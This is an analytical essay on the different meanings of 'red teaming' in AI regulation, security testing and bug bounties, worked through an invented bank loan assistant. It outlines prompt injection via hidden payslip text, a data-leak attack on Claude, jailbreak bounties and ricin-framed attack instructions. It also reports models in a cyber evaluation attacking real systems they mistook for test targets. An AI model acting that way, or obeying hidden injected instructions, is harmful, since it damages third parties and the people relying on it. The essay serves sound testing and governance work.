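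Developers can choose to follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they meet the act's requirements, though this isn't conclusive evidence. The code's chapter on safety and security concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, according to Commission guidance. Its examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, "red-teaming and other methods of adversarial testing", and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something. The RAND study that Ee and colleagues used as an example of red teaming would probably be an uplift study under the code.

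Signatories must include some open-ended testing, which looks for unexpected behaviour. They must also make their safeguards robust against jailbreaks and attackers who retrain a model. Under the code, every signatory must assess four risks: weapons such as biological and chemical ones, loss of human control, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider discrimination when they look for systemic risks beyond these four. The American order put discriminatory outputs near the top of its list.

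The code uses "risk modelling" instead of "threat modelling" because the latter "has a specific meaning in cybersecurity", but its glossary doesn't define red teaming. The code also uses red teaming in a second sense, which is much closer to a conventional red-team exercise. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a requirement for "frequent red-teaming" to check who can get into a developer's networks and buildings.

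This has already led to a questionable reading. HackerOne's *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* lists "frequent red teaming" among the code's requirements and explains it as finding weaknesses in models, a service HackerOne sells. If ASIS has the context right, a developer could buy a lot of this testing without finding out whether an intruder can copy the model from the developer's servers.

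EU law calls a red-team exercise at a bank "penetration testing" and gives "red teaming" as an example of how to test an AI model. A bank that develops its own advanced model could in principle need both kinds of test.

### American federal and state law

No federal rule has replaced the order's definition with a general duty to red-team. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 after Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The 2026 order relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily and states that its testing framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of models before release.

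Some states have gone further by protecting firms that look for their own faults. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain uses of AI, including intentional unlawful discrimination. A firm has a defence if it discovers a violation through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing". The act doesn't define red-team testing, but whether a test counts as red teaming hardly matters, because the defence covers other testing too. An employer that discovered a violation with an ordinary bias test could also use the defence.

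The Texas act also gives a legal role to NIST's Profile, a voluntary document whose definition of red teaming comes from a now-revoked federal order. A firm that discovers a violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the Profile or another recognised framework.

Colorado tied the term to NIST more directly. Its AI Act, as passed in 2024, was meant to prevent discrimination by systems that make important decisions, such as whom to hire. A firm could defend itself if it found and corrected a violation through adversarial testing or red teaming "as those terms are defined or used by" NIST, and if it also complied with NIST's risk framework or an equivalent.

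NIST uses the term "red teaming" in several ways. For example, a comparison of matched CVs counts as red teaming under the Profile, but not under the definitions in NIST's security glossary or the ARIA report. The firm might not have had to show that the comparison was red teaming, because the act also accepted violations that the firm found through internal review or user feedback.

Colorado's legislators failed to agree on changes to the act in 2025 and postponed its start from February to June 2026. The 2024 text is good evidence of what its drafters meant by red teaming, but a firm that wants to rely on the defence needs to check the current law.

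California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how they use outside assessors. The act doesn't define red teaming, so developers can choose how to describe their tests. Much of the final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is based on SB 53.

### What the label means for outside researchers

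A company has permission to test its own model, but an outside researcher may not, and US legal protections mainly cover security researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noticed this problem in the 2023 order and suggested that definitions and legal protections might have to change as AI red teaming spread. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that wants better legal conditions for security research, focused its comments to NIST on AI testing and red teaming.

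The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass the technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. An exemption allows good-faith security research, which means testing, investigating or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability". A researcher who shows that an email assistant leaks files is looking for a security flaw, but one who shows that a model gives women worse career advice probably isn't, even if both call their work red teaming.

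For both researchers, the exemption is also limited to software on a device they lawfully acquired or on a system whose owner has given permission. Most of the leading models run on their developers' servers, so a researcher who bypassed an access control there without permission would fall outside the exemption even when looking for a security flaw.

In 2024 the US Copyright Office considered a separate copyright exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI, including bias and harmful outputs. It recommended against one, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, agreed. The Office accepted that the research was important, but found that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control over their own platforms, such as their power to suspend accounts, and that an exemption would not solve them. The decision stands until the next set of exemptions,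 due in October 2027.

By that reasoning, researchers may not need an exemption to type unusual requests into a chatbot, because doing so may not bypass a technical lock. They still have no protection against losing their accounts, which can end a study as effectively as a lawsuit.

The other main law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research, which it defines in much the same way as the copyright exemption does. That policy may not cover research into bias. It also binds only federal prosecutors, and the Act allows private lawsuits, so a company can still sue even a security researcher. Ordinary use of a public chatbot is unlikely to count as unauthorised access, but the risk grows if a researcher creates false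 accounts or gets around a ban.

The EU code protects evaluators based on their role and conduct, whether or not their work counts as security research. Companies that sign it agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models. This includes the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been assessed. The companies may not retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings. A company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings.

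In return, the evaluators have to meet conditions. For example, they may not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential data or use their findings to make threats. The protection also appears to cover only evaluators whom a company has accepted under its own published criteria, and the access is for studying systemic risks. This protection would probably not cover a student who found caste prejudice while using a public chatbot.

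## What goes wrong when an organisation combines these tests?

A large organisation may need several of these tests and can reasonably commission all of them. Problems start when managers read the results as if every team had measured the same thing, or apply the rules of one test to another. Some of these failures have happened at named companies, while others are untested predictions.

### Four reports on one loan assistant

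In this invented example, a bank uses an assistant built on a language model to handle loan applications. Customers ask it questions and upload payslips and bank statements, and it approves or refuses each loan. The bank has commissioned four tests, and each team has titled its report "red team".

| Test | Result | What the result supports | What the testers gave the assistant to read |
|---|---|---|---|
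| Penetration test | 14 vulnerabilities | The servers in the scope had at least 14 weaknesses that need repair | Nothing, because they attacked the web servers |
| Red-team exercise | Twelve weeks long, detected on day 31 | An intruder using the same routes could go unnoticed for a month | Nothing, because they got in through staff email |
| Safety test | 6 violations in 2,000 prompts | The assistant broke the bank's rules on 0.3% of these prompts | Typed questions |
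| Bias test | Approval rates of 71% and 66% in two groups of 1,000 | The assistant approved one group more often than the other | Applications with ordinary documents |

A dishonest applicant could add white text to a payslip, telling the assistant to treat the income as verified. None of the four teams tried this kind of attack, known as prompt injection, but a director who saw four reports called "red team" could easily assume that one of them had.

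The number of vulnerabilities shows how much repair work the bank has, but not how secure its servers are, since another team might have found 20. The exercise is also hard to judge only from the fact that the blue team noticed the attackers on day 31. The blue team did fairly well if the attackers were still looking for passwords by then, but was 11 days too late if they had reached the payment system on day 20.

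Even at a violation rate of 0.3%, enough attempts will probably produce a violation. If each attempt is independent and has that chance of success, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. An attacker would have about an even chance after 231 attempts. If the bank's customers made 1,000 such attempts a day, the bank should expect about three violations daily.

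A perfect score would not have ruled out violations either. Suppose the testers had drawn 2,000 prompts at random from everything customers ask, and the assistant had broken no rules. If the true violation rate were 0.15%, a result that good would occur about 5% of the time, because 0.9985²⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. The bank's 95% upper bound on the rate would therefore be about 0.15%. At that rate, the next 1,000 conversations would have a 78% chance of including at least one violation.

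Even this modest conclusion depends on random sampling, but testers try whatever looks promising, and when something works they often try variations on it. The six violations could be six separate weaknesses or one weakness found six times. The 0.3% figure may be far too high for ordinary customers, who aren't attacking the assistant, and far too low for a criminal who has found a trick that works.

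The bias test measured a difference in approval rates that may affect many more people. The assistant approved 710 applicants in one group and 660 in the other. If the groups' true approval rates were the same, a gap at least that large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The true gap is plausibly between about one and nine percentage points. If it is five points, 50 more people in every 1,000 are refused a loan in the group with the lower rate.

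However, the approval rates don't show why the gap exists. If the testers used real applications, one group might have had lower incomes or larger debts. If they used applications that differed only in the applicant's group, the assistant must have responded to the group or to something that suggested it.

Adding or averaging these results would not make sense. If the bank added the 14 vulnerabilities to the six violations and reported 20 findings, it would be counting a missing software update and a reply about how to fake a payslip as the same unit. The total would also leave out the bias test, which produced a difference rather than a list of findings.

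### What 17 practitioners meant by red teaming

A bank could receive four such reports without anyone trying to mislead it, because testers' ideas of red teaming depend partly on where they work. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with people who did. The interviewees included company employees, outside contractors, university researchers and an expert in risk management.

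Contractors at outsourcing firms described red teaming as simulating hackers to find security flaws. An employee of a technology company said his role was to evaluate how systems and users reacted, and that he was "not here just to attack or steal information". The risk expert, who had helped test a government chatbot, compared the work to content moderation done in advance. If the bank asked all three for "AI red teaming", it could get three different tests.

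Ren and colleagues also found that the same people often did both red-team and blue-team work. One participant researched threats, designed attacks, carried them out and then recommended fixes. This can be efficient in a small company, but it leaves no separate group of defenders who might notice an attack, so a result like "detected on day 31" would be meaningless.

These interviews are good evidence that the definitions vary, but not good evidence of how common each one is. The researchers recruited participants through social networks and referrals, and excluded people whose work did not concern harm to users, such as two who tested AI in textile factories. More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience. A sample with more security specialists might have produced different descriptions of the work.

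### A result read as a guarantee

When a company promises to red-team a model for safety, it is promising to look for problems, but CSET warns that people often hear a promise that the model will be safe afterwards. Red teaming can prove that a model has a weakness, but not that it has none. Like a penetration test, it doesn't make anything safer until somebody fixes what the testers found.

CSET adds that a result describes a model at one moment. If the bank's supplier replaced the model a month after the tests, the safety and bias results would describe an assistant that no longer existed, though the list of server vulnerabilities might still be accurate.

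CSET based these warnings on a workshop, so they are informed opinion about how people read results, not measurements. Ren and colleagues provide more direct evidence of why a good result may deserve little trust. A contractor told them that on the fifth day of a test, his boss was already hinting that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later.

Another contractor's team tested weather-prediction software and paused the sensors connected to it. The team also generated reports of invented weather disasters. Managers at first thought they could use these reports to promote the product, but later became furious and ordered the team to stop. The defenders could not fix the flaw because it was in the system's design.

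Timing helps explain the pressure. Eleven participants said red teaming came after the software had been built, when a serious finding could force expensive changes or delay the release. If managers cut a test short, its report could look much like one from a test that found little.

Some organisations test only enough to satisfy a regulator. One risk expert worked from a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would use any of those terms. A chatbot could pass by avoiding the terms in its replies to those prompts and still give dangerous advice in different words.

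An engineer at an e-commerce company said that regulators were unlikely to single out her company, so it aimed to be "the second least" compliant, not the least. This is one person's account, but it shows how a company could use red teaming to avoid punishment without learning much about its product.

### Gaps between teams

Neither software testing nor model testing covered the payslip, which is the kind of gap Sinha and colleagues want to close. Singh and colleagues point out that red teaming in other fields often reveals organisational gaps that can make a system fail. At the bank, no prompt typed into the assistant would have revealed that each team expected another to check the documents.

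The bank is invented, but a misunderstanding between organisations led to real break-ins in 2026. Anthropic was measuring how well its models could hack in test environments that were supposed to be isolated. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left these environments connected to the internet. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise and broke into them with basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. In one case, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack shared its name with a real one.

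Anthropic reports that the incidents involved three models and that the earliest took place in April. At least 12 weeks later, on 23 July, it began reviewing the test records and stopped all its cyber evaluations.

The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses for its public models, though they still had their safety training. Running without these safeguards is normal in a capability evaluation, but it is much more dangerous when the model can reach other people's computers. According to Axios, Anthropic believes the missing safeguards would have blocked the attacks.

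A capability evaluation may need a written list of permitted targets, as a penetration test does, even when its environment is meant to be sealed. Once Anthropic's environment was online, the company was in effect running unauthorised penetration tests on strangers' systems.

### Who should know about the test

The bank's exercise could measure detection only because the blue team had no warning. A safety test may instead benefit from cooperation between the developer and the testers, as when OpenAI gave SecureBio versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards switched on. If the bank ran its safety test with the same secrecy as its exercise, the test would be less informative.

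But a test can also mislead when developers know too much about it beforehand. Ren and colleagues found that developers who see a list of risks before a test often strengthen the model against those risks. If the bank's developers had received the 2,000 prompts a week early and blocked most of them, the 0.3% would mainly reflect their preparation for those prompts. Customers who worded the same requests differently might get very different results.

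Close contact can influence the testers as well. One researcher told Ren and colleagues that red-teamers who know how their coworkers trained a model tend to look for faults in that training, which makes their attacks predictable. In the government test, a manager told the team to use their imaginations, because engineers would already have blocked any attack described online. A penetration tester would normally still check for known flaws.

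These accounts explain how too much or too little secrecy could distort a test's result, but none measures by how much. Measuring that would require running the same test with and without a warning.

### Severity scores for harmful text

Security teams rank vulnerabilities by severity so that they can repair the worst first. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which bases a score on factors such as how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and what damage would follow. This works well for a flaw that exposes customers' records, but badly for an AI system's reply that encourages a customer in debt to harm themselves, because the harm involves no stolen data or interrupted service.

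Intigriti's *Beyond CVSS* argues that CVSS still suits many AI security findings, but recommends scoring safety findings by the outcomes that matter to the customer. Intigriti runs bug-bounty programmes, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the distinction is sound. Unlike a missing server update, which is the same flaw whoever finds it, a model's reply can do very different amounts of harm depending on who reads it.

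Microsoft already treats prompt injection and harmful content separately. It rates a prompt injection as critical if an attacker can use it to take another user's data without any action by that user, and as important if the user has to click on something. It classes harmful content only as in or out of scope for investigation, "without severity ratings". To decide whether content is in scope, it considers how detailed the answer was, whether the information was already available, and how the user interacted with the system.

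Microsoft's content categories range from information about biological weapons to inappropriate language. They include fairness, which covers unequal treatment based on demographic characteristics. The bank's approval gap would fit that category if the assistant had caused it, but it would have no severity rating. A manager who sorted all the findings by severity might rank it below every server flaw or overlook it.

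Giving the gap a security score would not help, because these scores rate how difficult an attack is and no attacker exploits the gap. The design of the scores suggests a risk that companies will rank harmful behaviour too low, but there is little evidence of how often this happens.

### Repairs sent to the wrong team

A finding is useful only if it reaches someone who can fix the fault. In March 2024 Jones, a Microsoft employee, publicly criticised Copilot Designer, the company's image generator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. WHDH reported his complaint that harmless prompts could produce harmful pictures. The prompt "car accident", for example, sometimes produced a sexualised image of a woman.

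Jones described his job as "red teaming", meaning he looked for places where products might be vulnerable to bad actors. But people could get this result without acting badly, so it was a fault in the product as well as an opportunity for misuse.

Jones said that Microsoft first advised him to take his findings to OpenAI, which he did (Fortune, 2024). He agreed that the core problem was in OpenAI's model, but said that ChatGPT users would not get the same harmful pictures from it because the two companies had put different safeguards around it. If he was right, Microsoft could have reduced the harm without waiting for a new model. This is Jones's account, so it is better evidence of how he thought the handling of his report went wrong than of why Microsoft acted as it did.

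A clearer case began on 25 October 2025, when a security researcher reported a way to make Claude send a user's private data to an attacker. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, the researcher's own account, says that Anthropic closed the report within an hour, calling it a model safety issue and therefore out of scope. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* reports that Anthropic later said such leaks were in scope and blamed a "process hiccup".

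That mistake is easy to make because the attack began with text that influenced the model, which looks like a safety problem, and ended with stolen data, which is a security problem. Someone sorting reports by cause would send this one to the safety team, while someone sorting by effect would send it to the security team. We can't tell from one corrected mistake how often this happens, but the payslip attack would be just as hard to sort.

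The bank's other findings could go to the wrong team in less obvious ways. The network team can update a server but can't retrain a supplier's model to stop six kinds of forbidden reply. The bias report might go to the people who maintain the assistant's text filter because it concerns "responsible AI", but filtering words would not change any loan decisions.

### What bug bounties leave out

An organisation can offer a bug bounty as well as commissioning tests. The developers of the largest models do, but they pay for only some kinds of fault. In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbots' outputs, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Several such programmes now exist, mostly separate from security bounties.

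OpenAI has three programmes. Its security programme pays for software vulnerabilities and offers the largest rewards. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that an exceptional critical finding can earn a base reward of $100,000, or up to $172,000 with bonuses.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a public safety programme that covers hijacked agents and other abuse but excludes jailbreaks. The company says a jailbreak that only produces rude language, or information a search engine would find, has no clear effect on safety. Through a third, private programme, OpenAI (2026) pays accepted researchers up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that defeats its whole set of biological safety questions.

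Anthropic divides the work in a similar way. The May 2026 version of its public bounty policy has a section called "Model Safety and Red Teaming", whose main purpose is to exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and invented facts. Researchers can email these to the company instead. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for new universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats. Researchers have to apply, and the company directs reports of technical flaws elsewhere.

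The table shows where different findings about the two companies' products would go.

| Finding | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw that exposes accounts | Security bounty | Security bounty |
| Hidden instructions that make an agent leak data | Safety bounty, if the attack works at least half the time | Security bounty, as the company confirmed in 2025 |
| A universal jailbreak for biological threats | Private bounty | Private bounty |
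| A jailbreak that produces rude language | No bounty | No bounty, but researchers can report it by email |
| Answers that treat two groups differently | No listed category, though the company may consider serious harms case by case | No bounty, but researchers can report it by email |

The same attack can therefore be a safety issue at one company and a security issue at the other. OpenAI expects this confusion, since its safety and security teams may pass reports to each other.

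SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that in October 2025 Google excluded prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues from its new bug bounty programme for AI vulnerabilities, although it encourages people to report them in other ways. The exclusion probably doesn't apply to a data leak that began with a prompt injection, because the leak is itself a security problem. Two Google managers admitted that under the earlier rules "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

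There are good reasons for these exclusions. Almost anyone can get a model to say something rude, and a company that paid for every example would soon have more reports than it could read. A security team is also poorly placed to repair a model's training. But if a bounty programme doesn't pay for jailbreaks, a low number of reports is not evidence that jailbreaks are rare.

A rule about reliability can exclude serious attacks as well. OpenAI requires a hijacking attack on an agent to work at least 50% of the time. An attack that works only 10% of the time would not qualify, yet a criminal who tried it on 20 people would have an 88% chance of at least one success. The threshold keeps OpenAI from investigating flukes, but attacks that fall below it can still do harm.

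The shared name also causes confusion about what outside researchers are allowed to do. Anthropic's responsible disclosure policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models", along with phishing and attacks that overload a service. Its public bounty also rules out breaking into its buildings and deceiving staff, which are ordinary methods in a red-team exercise. A researcher invited to find security flaws in Anthropic's systems is therefore not allowed to do either of the things people most often call red teaming.

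Different rules on publication make the results harder to compare. Anthropic supports the right of researchers in its security programme to publish what they find if they agree the timing with the company, but researchers in its jailbreak programme sign a non-disclosure agreement and need permission to describe even a jailbreak that the company has fixed. OpenAI also requires a non-disclosure agreement for its biological programme. Secrecy is sensible when a published jailbreak might work on another company's model, but outsiders will see a larger share of the repaired software flaws than of the repaired jailbreaks.

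Public catalogues may increase this imbalance. OpenAI (2025) adds a technical flaw to the CVE list, the standard public register of software vulnerabilities, if an outsider finds it and it could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the company's systems or data. A five-point gap in loan approvals would compromise none of these, so someone who judged a product by its CVE entries would not learn about the gap.

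### Testers who read disturbing material

A contract for a penetration test will cover who pays if a server crashes, but it is less likely to cover what happens if a tester spends weeks reading about suicide or looking at violent pictures, because attacking a server seldom involves either. If the bank gave its safety test to the same supplier on the same terms, the omission might go unnoticed.

This had already happened among the practitioners Ren and colleagues interviewed. Most of their companies offered no formal psychological support, and co-workers had to look after each other. One contractor said the company gave some guidance in meetings but left testers to look after their own mental health. A researcher described labelling harmful pictures for hours to train automatic tools meant to spare people such work.

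The work often went to people with little power to refuse it. One team had only four members, all part-time interns. On a government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team. At an e-commerce company, an employee recalled that managers had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, partly because they thought the work was bad for the men's health. Her account comes from one company, and only two of the study's 17 participants were women, so we can't tell from it how common the practice is.

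One company that was testing an AI system for psychological therapy did better, at least for the public. It arranged for a counsellor to speak to users who showed signs of distress, because it felt responsible for people helping with the test.

Sinha and colleagues recognise that security teams would have to change here. They compare the risks to testers with those content moderators face, and recommend limiting testers' exposure and providing recovery services whenever a test covers psychological harm. A team that budgets for AI red teaming as if it were a penetration test would have no money set aside for either measure.

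## How can a test be named and described so that it is not misread?

There are three main proposals for preventing these misreadings. One is to reserve "red teaming" for simulated attackers and give every other test its own name. Another is to keep the broad term but add a qualifier, such as "safety", "security" or "bias". The third is to let testers choose any name, as long as each report describes the test in a fixed format. The three are compatible, but the fixed format would have helped the bank most, because its director could not have learned from even a precise name that nobody had tried a payslip with hidden instructions.

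### Reserving the term for simulated attackers

Under the strictest proposal, a team could call its work red teaming only if it imitated an attacker with a goal. The bank's covert exercise would keep the name, while the comparison of approval rates would be called a bias test. A director who read "bias test" on a report's cover probably wouldn't think that anyone had attacked the assistant.

Even companies that do a lot of red teaming have complained about how the term is used. According to Feffer and colleagues, Google told NIST that people often used it as a "catch-all" for AI safety testing, which was "confusing and potentially counter-productive". The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives of large American companies, asked for definitions that are consistent around the world.

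A rule about attackers would still leave very different tests under one name. CISA's testers played an attacker when they sent phishing emails to an infrastructure operator, and so does a volunteer who tries to jailbreak a chatbot. Security companies don't agree on the boundary between red teaming and penetration testing either. usd (2026), which sells penetration tests, points out that the services in OWASP's AI red teaming guidance would commonly be called "penetration tests" in German-speaking markets. A bank in Munich could order "red teaming" expecting a covert exercise and receive a test of its chatbot.

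Nobody can enforce the narrow meaning, and several laws and years of published reports use the broad one. OpenAI said in 2023 that it was working on clearer terminology, but it still uses "red teaming" for searches for jailbreaks in its 2026 system cards.

### Keeping the broad term and adding a qualifier

The best argument for a broad term is that it brings together specialists who would otherwise work apart. Feffer and colleagues, who are among the term's sharper critics, still think it may be valuable as a "big-tent idea". Majumdar and colleagues want technical staff to look for a model's weaknesses, policy experts to look for conflicts with regulations, and specialists in the product's field to judge what would happen in real use. They want the whole group to ask whether the system serves people's interests and whether it could work against them.

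OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) applies the same idea to a company's existing departments. Experts on bias and on poisoned training data may belong to separate teams, and the guide puts their work into one plan. If the bank had drawn up such a plan, someone might have asked who was checking the uploaded documents. But this is an argument for a shared plan, which the bank could have had while still giving each test its own name.

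OWASP defines red teaming very broadly, to cover user safety, operator security, trust and performance gaps. Its guide also expands "adversary" to include the model itself, so an ordinary wrong answer can count as the work of an adversary. Restricting red teaming to adversarial tests would therefore exclude hardly anything. OWASP tells everyone involved to agree on the scope of a test "to avoid miscommunication".

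Qualifiers such as NVIDIA's "security" and "content-based" red teaming can reduce the confusion. Several organisations that commented to NIST, including OpenAI and Mozilla, wanted it to distinguish red teaming of a model from red teaming of the whole system. But people can disagree about what a qualifier means. OWASP's guide uses "safety" in one passage for the protection of users, as opposed to the security of the operator, but in another it treats backdoors and data poisoning as part of AI safety. A reader who sees "safety red teaming" on a report therefore cannot be sure whether the testers tried to steal data.

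The guide's division of the work into four phases is more informative:

- **Model:** tests of the model itself, including for bias and toxic replies.
- **Implementation:** tests of guardrails and of the documents that the model draws on.
- **System:** tests of the surrounding software and its suppliers.
- **Runtime:** tests of how people, AI agents and business processes interact with the system.

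The payslip attack would fall mainly under implementation, so the director would have known from a report marked "model phase only" that nobody had tried it. Even so, the model phase includes both testing for bias and checking the model's files for malicious software, which need different people and produce different kinds of results.

A broad name causes less trouble for a department than for a report. Microsoft's AI Red Team can do many kinds of work under one name without misleading readers, as long as it specifies in each report which kind it did.

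### Sorting tests by method and purpose

In September 2023, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience held a workshop to inform British policy before that year's AI Safety Summit. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) reports the view that people in AI used the term "red teaming" loosely and that a shared taxonomy was "a crucial first step". The workshop also called for agreed practice on who should take part in red teaming and how to share the findings.

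Participants thought red teaming was useful for assessing known risks but of limited use for finding unknown or slowly developing ones. They also thought any legal mandate should focus on a company's whole approach to managing risk rather than on one method. Under such a mandate, companies would gain little by calling a routine check red teaming.

The most useful taxonomy for AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, because it separates a test's method from its purpose. It lists three common methods: benchmarks, which use standard questions; red teaming, which simulates an attack or deliberate misuse; and controlled trials, which compare people with and without access to an AI system.

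The Forum also lists three possible objectives. A maximal capability evaluation measures the most a model can do before it has guardrails. A safeguard evaluation examines what users can still get from the model once the guardrails are in place. An uplift study measures how much the model improves people's ability to carry out a harmful task.

A test's name is much clearer when it states both the method and the objective. Anthropic's 2023 work on biological weapons was red teaming to measure capability, while OpenAI's jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra were red teaming to evaluate safeguards. If the title included both parts, a reader would be less likely to conclude that a model lacks knowledge when strong safeguards are blocking its answers.

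The taxonomy uses the executive order's broad definition of red teaming, but then treats simulating an attacker as what usually distinguishes red teaming from a capability evaluation. It covers only safety tests of advanced AI before release, so it has no category for the bank's penetration test or covert exercise. It also doesn't mention bias.

### Questions for before, during and after a test

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues wrote a bank of questions for a red team to answer. They did this instead of settling on a name.

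Before the test, the team identifies the exact version of the model, its existing guardrails and its stage of development. It then explains its threat model by stating whether it wants to illustrate a few weaknesses, search for a wide range of them or assess the risk of a specific one. It decides what would count as success, how much risk is acceptable and who should take part. It also considers its own expertise, incentives and likely blind spots.

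During the test, the questions cover the testers' time, computing power, instructions, methods and access to the model, and whether their resources realistically match the adversary's. Afterwards, the team records what the test cost, whether it met its goals, and who may read the report. It must also justify anything it withholds, say who is responsible for repairs, and explain how it will check that the repairs work.

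The question bank is useful for planning because many of its questions are easy to overlook until it is too late. It is less suitable as a report, since a busy director probably wouldn't read all the answers. It also has no question about whether the defenders knew about the test, which a reader must know to interpret a red-team exercise. For reports, Feffer and colleagues suggest a shorter minimum: the resources used, how well the test met its original goals, the resulting repairs, and any other evaluations of the same system. They add that the team should report significant risks it knowingly left untested.

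In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a standard description of AI evaluations with six parts: who did the evaluation, what they evaluated, how, with what access and resources, how the evaluators were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. To see what reports already included, they scored 20 reports on leading AI systems from 2023 to 2025. Only seven included any information about the evaluators' access and resources, and only three about their selection, pay or conflicts of interest. None covered what would make the results out of date.

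Staufer and colleagues examined 21 regulations, voluntary frameworks and company policies, and found that only two required or recommended reporting the evaluators' access and resources.

Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that fuller descriptions take time, which evaluators often have little of, and that outsiders may be unable to check them. A test can also be fully described and still be poor. For example, under their scoring, a report that admitted it had no review and explained why could get full marks for that part.

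Some details may be unsafe to publish. In its comments to NIST, Google argued that developers need not publish many of the flaws they find unless users have to act or someone has maliciously exploited the flaw. A list of what testers left out could also help attackers. An organisation can reserve the full description for decision-makers and publish a redacted version.

### Why the instructions belong in the report

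One question in the 2024 bank asks what instructions the testers received. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how much these instructions matter. They reviewed 228 examples of AI red teaming and found that the instructions varied in 13 ways, including length and whether they defined harm.

They then had a language model rewrite each of five sets of instructions from real exercises for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the category, while the most specific asked for steps to make the poison ricin. The same model followed each set to write 100 attacks, and the researchers used every attack on five target models, making 22,500 attempts. After they removed failed responses, 20,812 remained.

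Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. Instructions that defined harm had a lower success rate than those that didn't, at 15.1% against 18.7%. The level of detail mattered more for some models than others. Against GLM-5.2, a well-guarded open-weight model, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only physical harm, but 5.3% when they specified ricin. A report that gave only one of these figures could make the model look fairly weak or fairly strong, depending on which it gave.

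The results for examples and definitions are less certain than those for the level of detail. Some of the five original texts had examples and others didn't, and the same was true of definitions, so another difference between the texts might explain the results. The attacks came from a model following instructions written for people, and human testers might respond differently.

A single successful attack shows that a failure is possible, even without the test's instructions, so Feffer, Qian and colleagues go too far in concluding that results without their instructions are "uninterpretable". Their warning is fair for comparisons of success rates, though, because a developer could lower its rate by changing the instructions without changing the model.

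### What to ask a provider

A customer can ask for much of this information before buying a test. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, published in February 2026, is meant to help buyers distinguish thorough adversarial testing from "jailbreak-only" services.

Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* describes the signs that OWASP recommends looking for in a provider. A good provider designs tests for the customer's own system, has people verify serious findings, and records attacks so that others can repeat them. Warning signs include promising complete coverage, presenting a stock collection of jailbreaks as original work, giving a score without explaining how it was calculated, and examining only a model's replies when the system can take actions.

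OWASP sets extra requirements for "advanced" systems, such as agents that use other software. usd objects that the split between simple and advanced is too coarse, since an apparently simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions in other systems. The bank's assistant, for example, looks like a chatbot but approves loans. usd also thinks OWASP gives too much prominence to automated tools. The company sells testing by human experts, so it has an interest in that argument, but its objection to the categories is valid regardless of that interest.

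### A one-page description

A short form can combine the most useful parts of these proposals. The organisation has to decide on the form before testing starts, because testers may not be able to reconstruct some details later. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes a similar practice, in which the company tells outside testers to document their findings, usually in a specific format. AISI Japan's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) includes examples of finished documents, which should make such forms easier to fill in.

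The table shows how the bank might describe its safety test, which found 6 violations in 2,000 prompts. The additional details are invented.

| Field | Entry | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Loan assistant 3.1 with its filters on, 2–13 March. The result expires if the bank changes the model or the filters. | The result also applies to later versions. |
| Simulated adversary or none | A customer without technical skills who wants help with fraud. For self-harm, testers played customers in distress, with no adversary. | A skilled attacker tried to break in and failed. |
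| Access | The public chat window, with typed messages only. | The testers examined the model's internal workings or its connections to other systems. |
| Harms in scope | Help with forging documents, encouragement of self-harm, and abuse. The testers' instructions are attached. | The 0.3% violation rate covers every kind of harm. |
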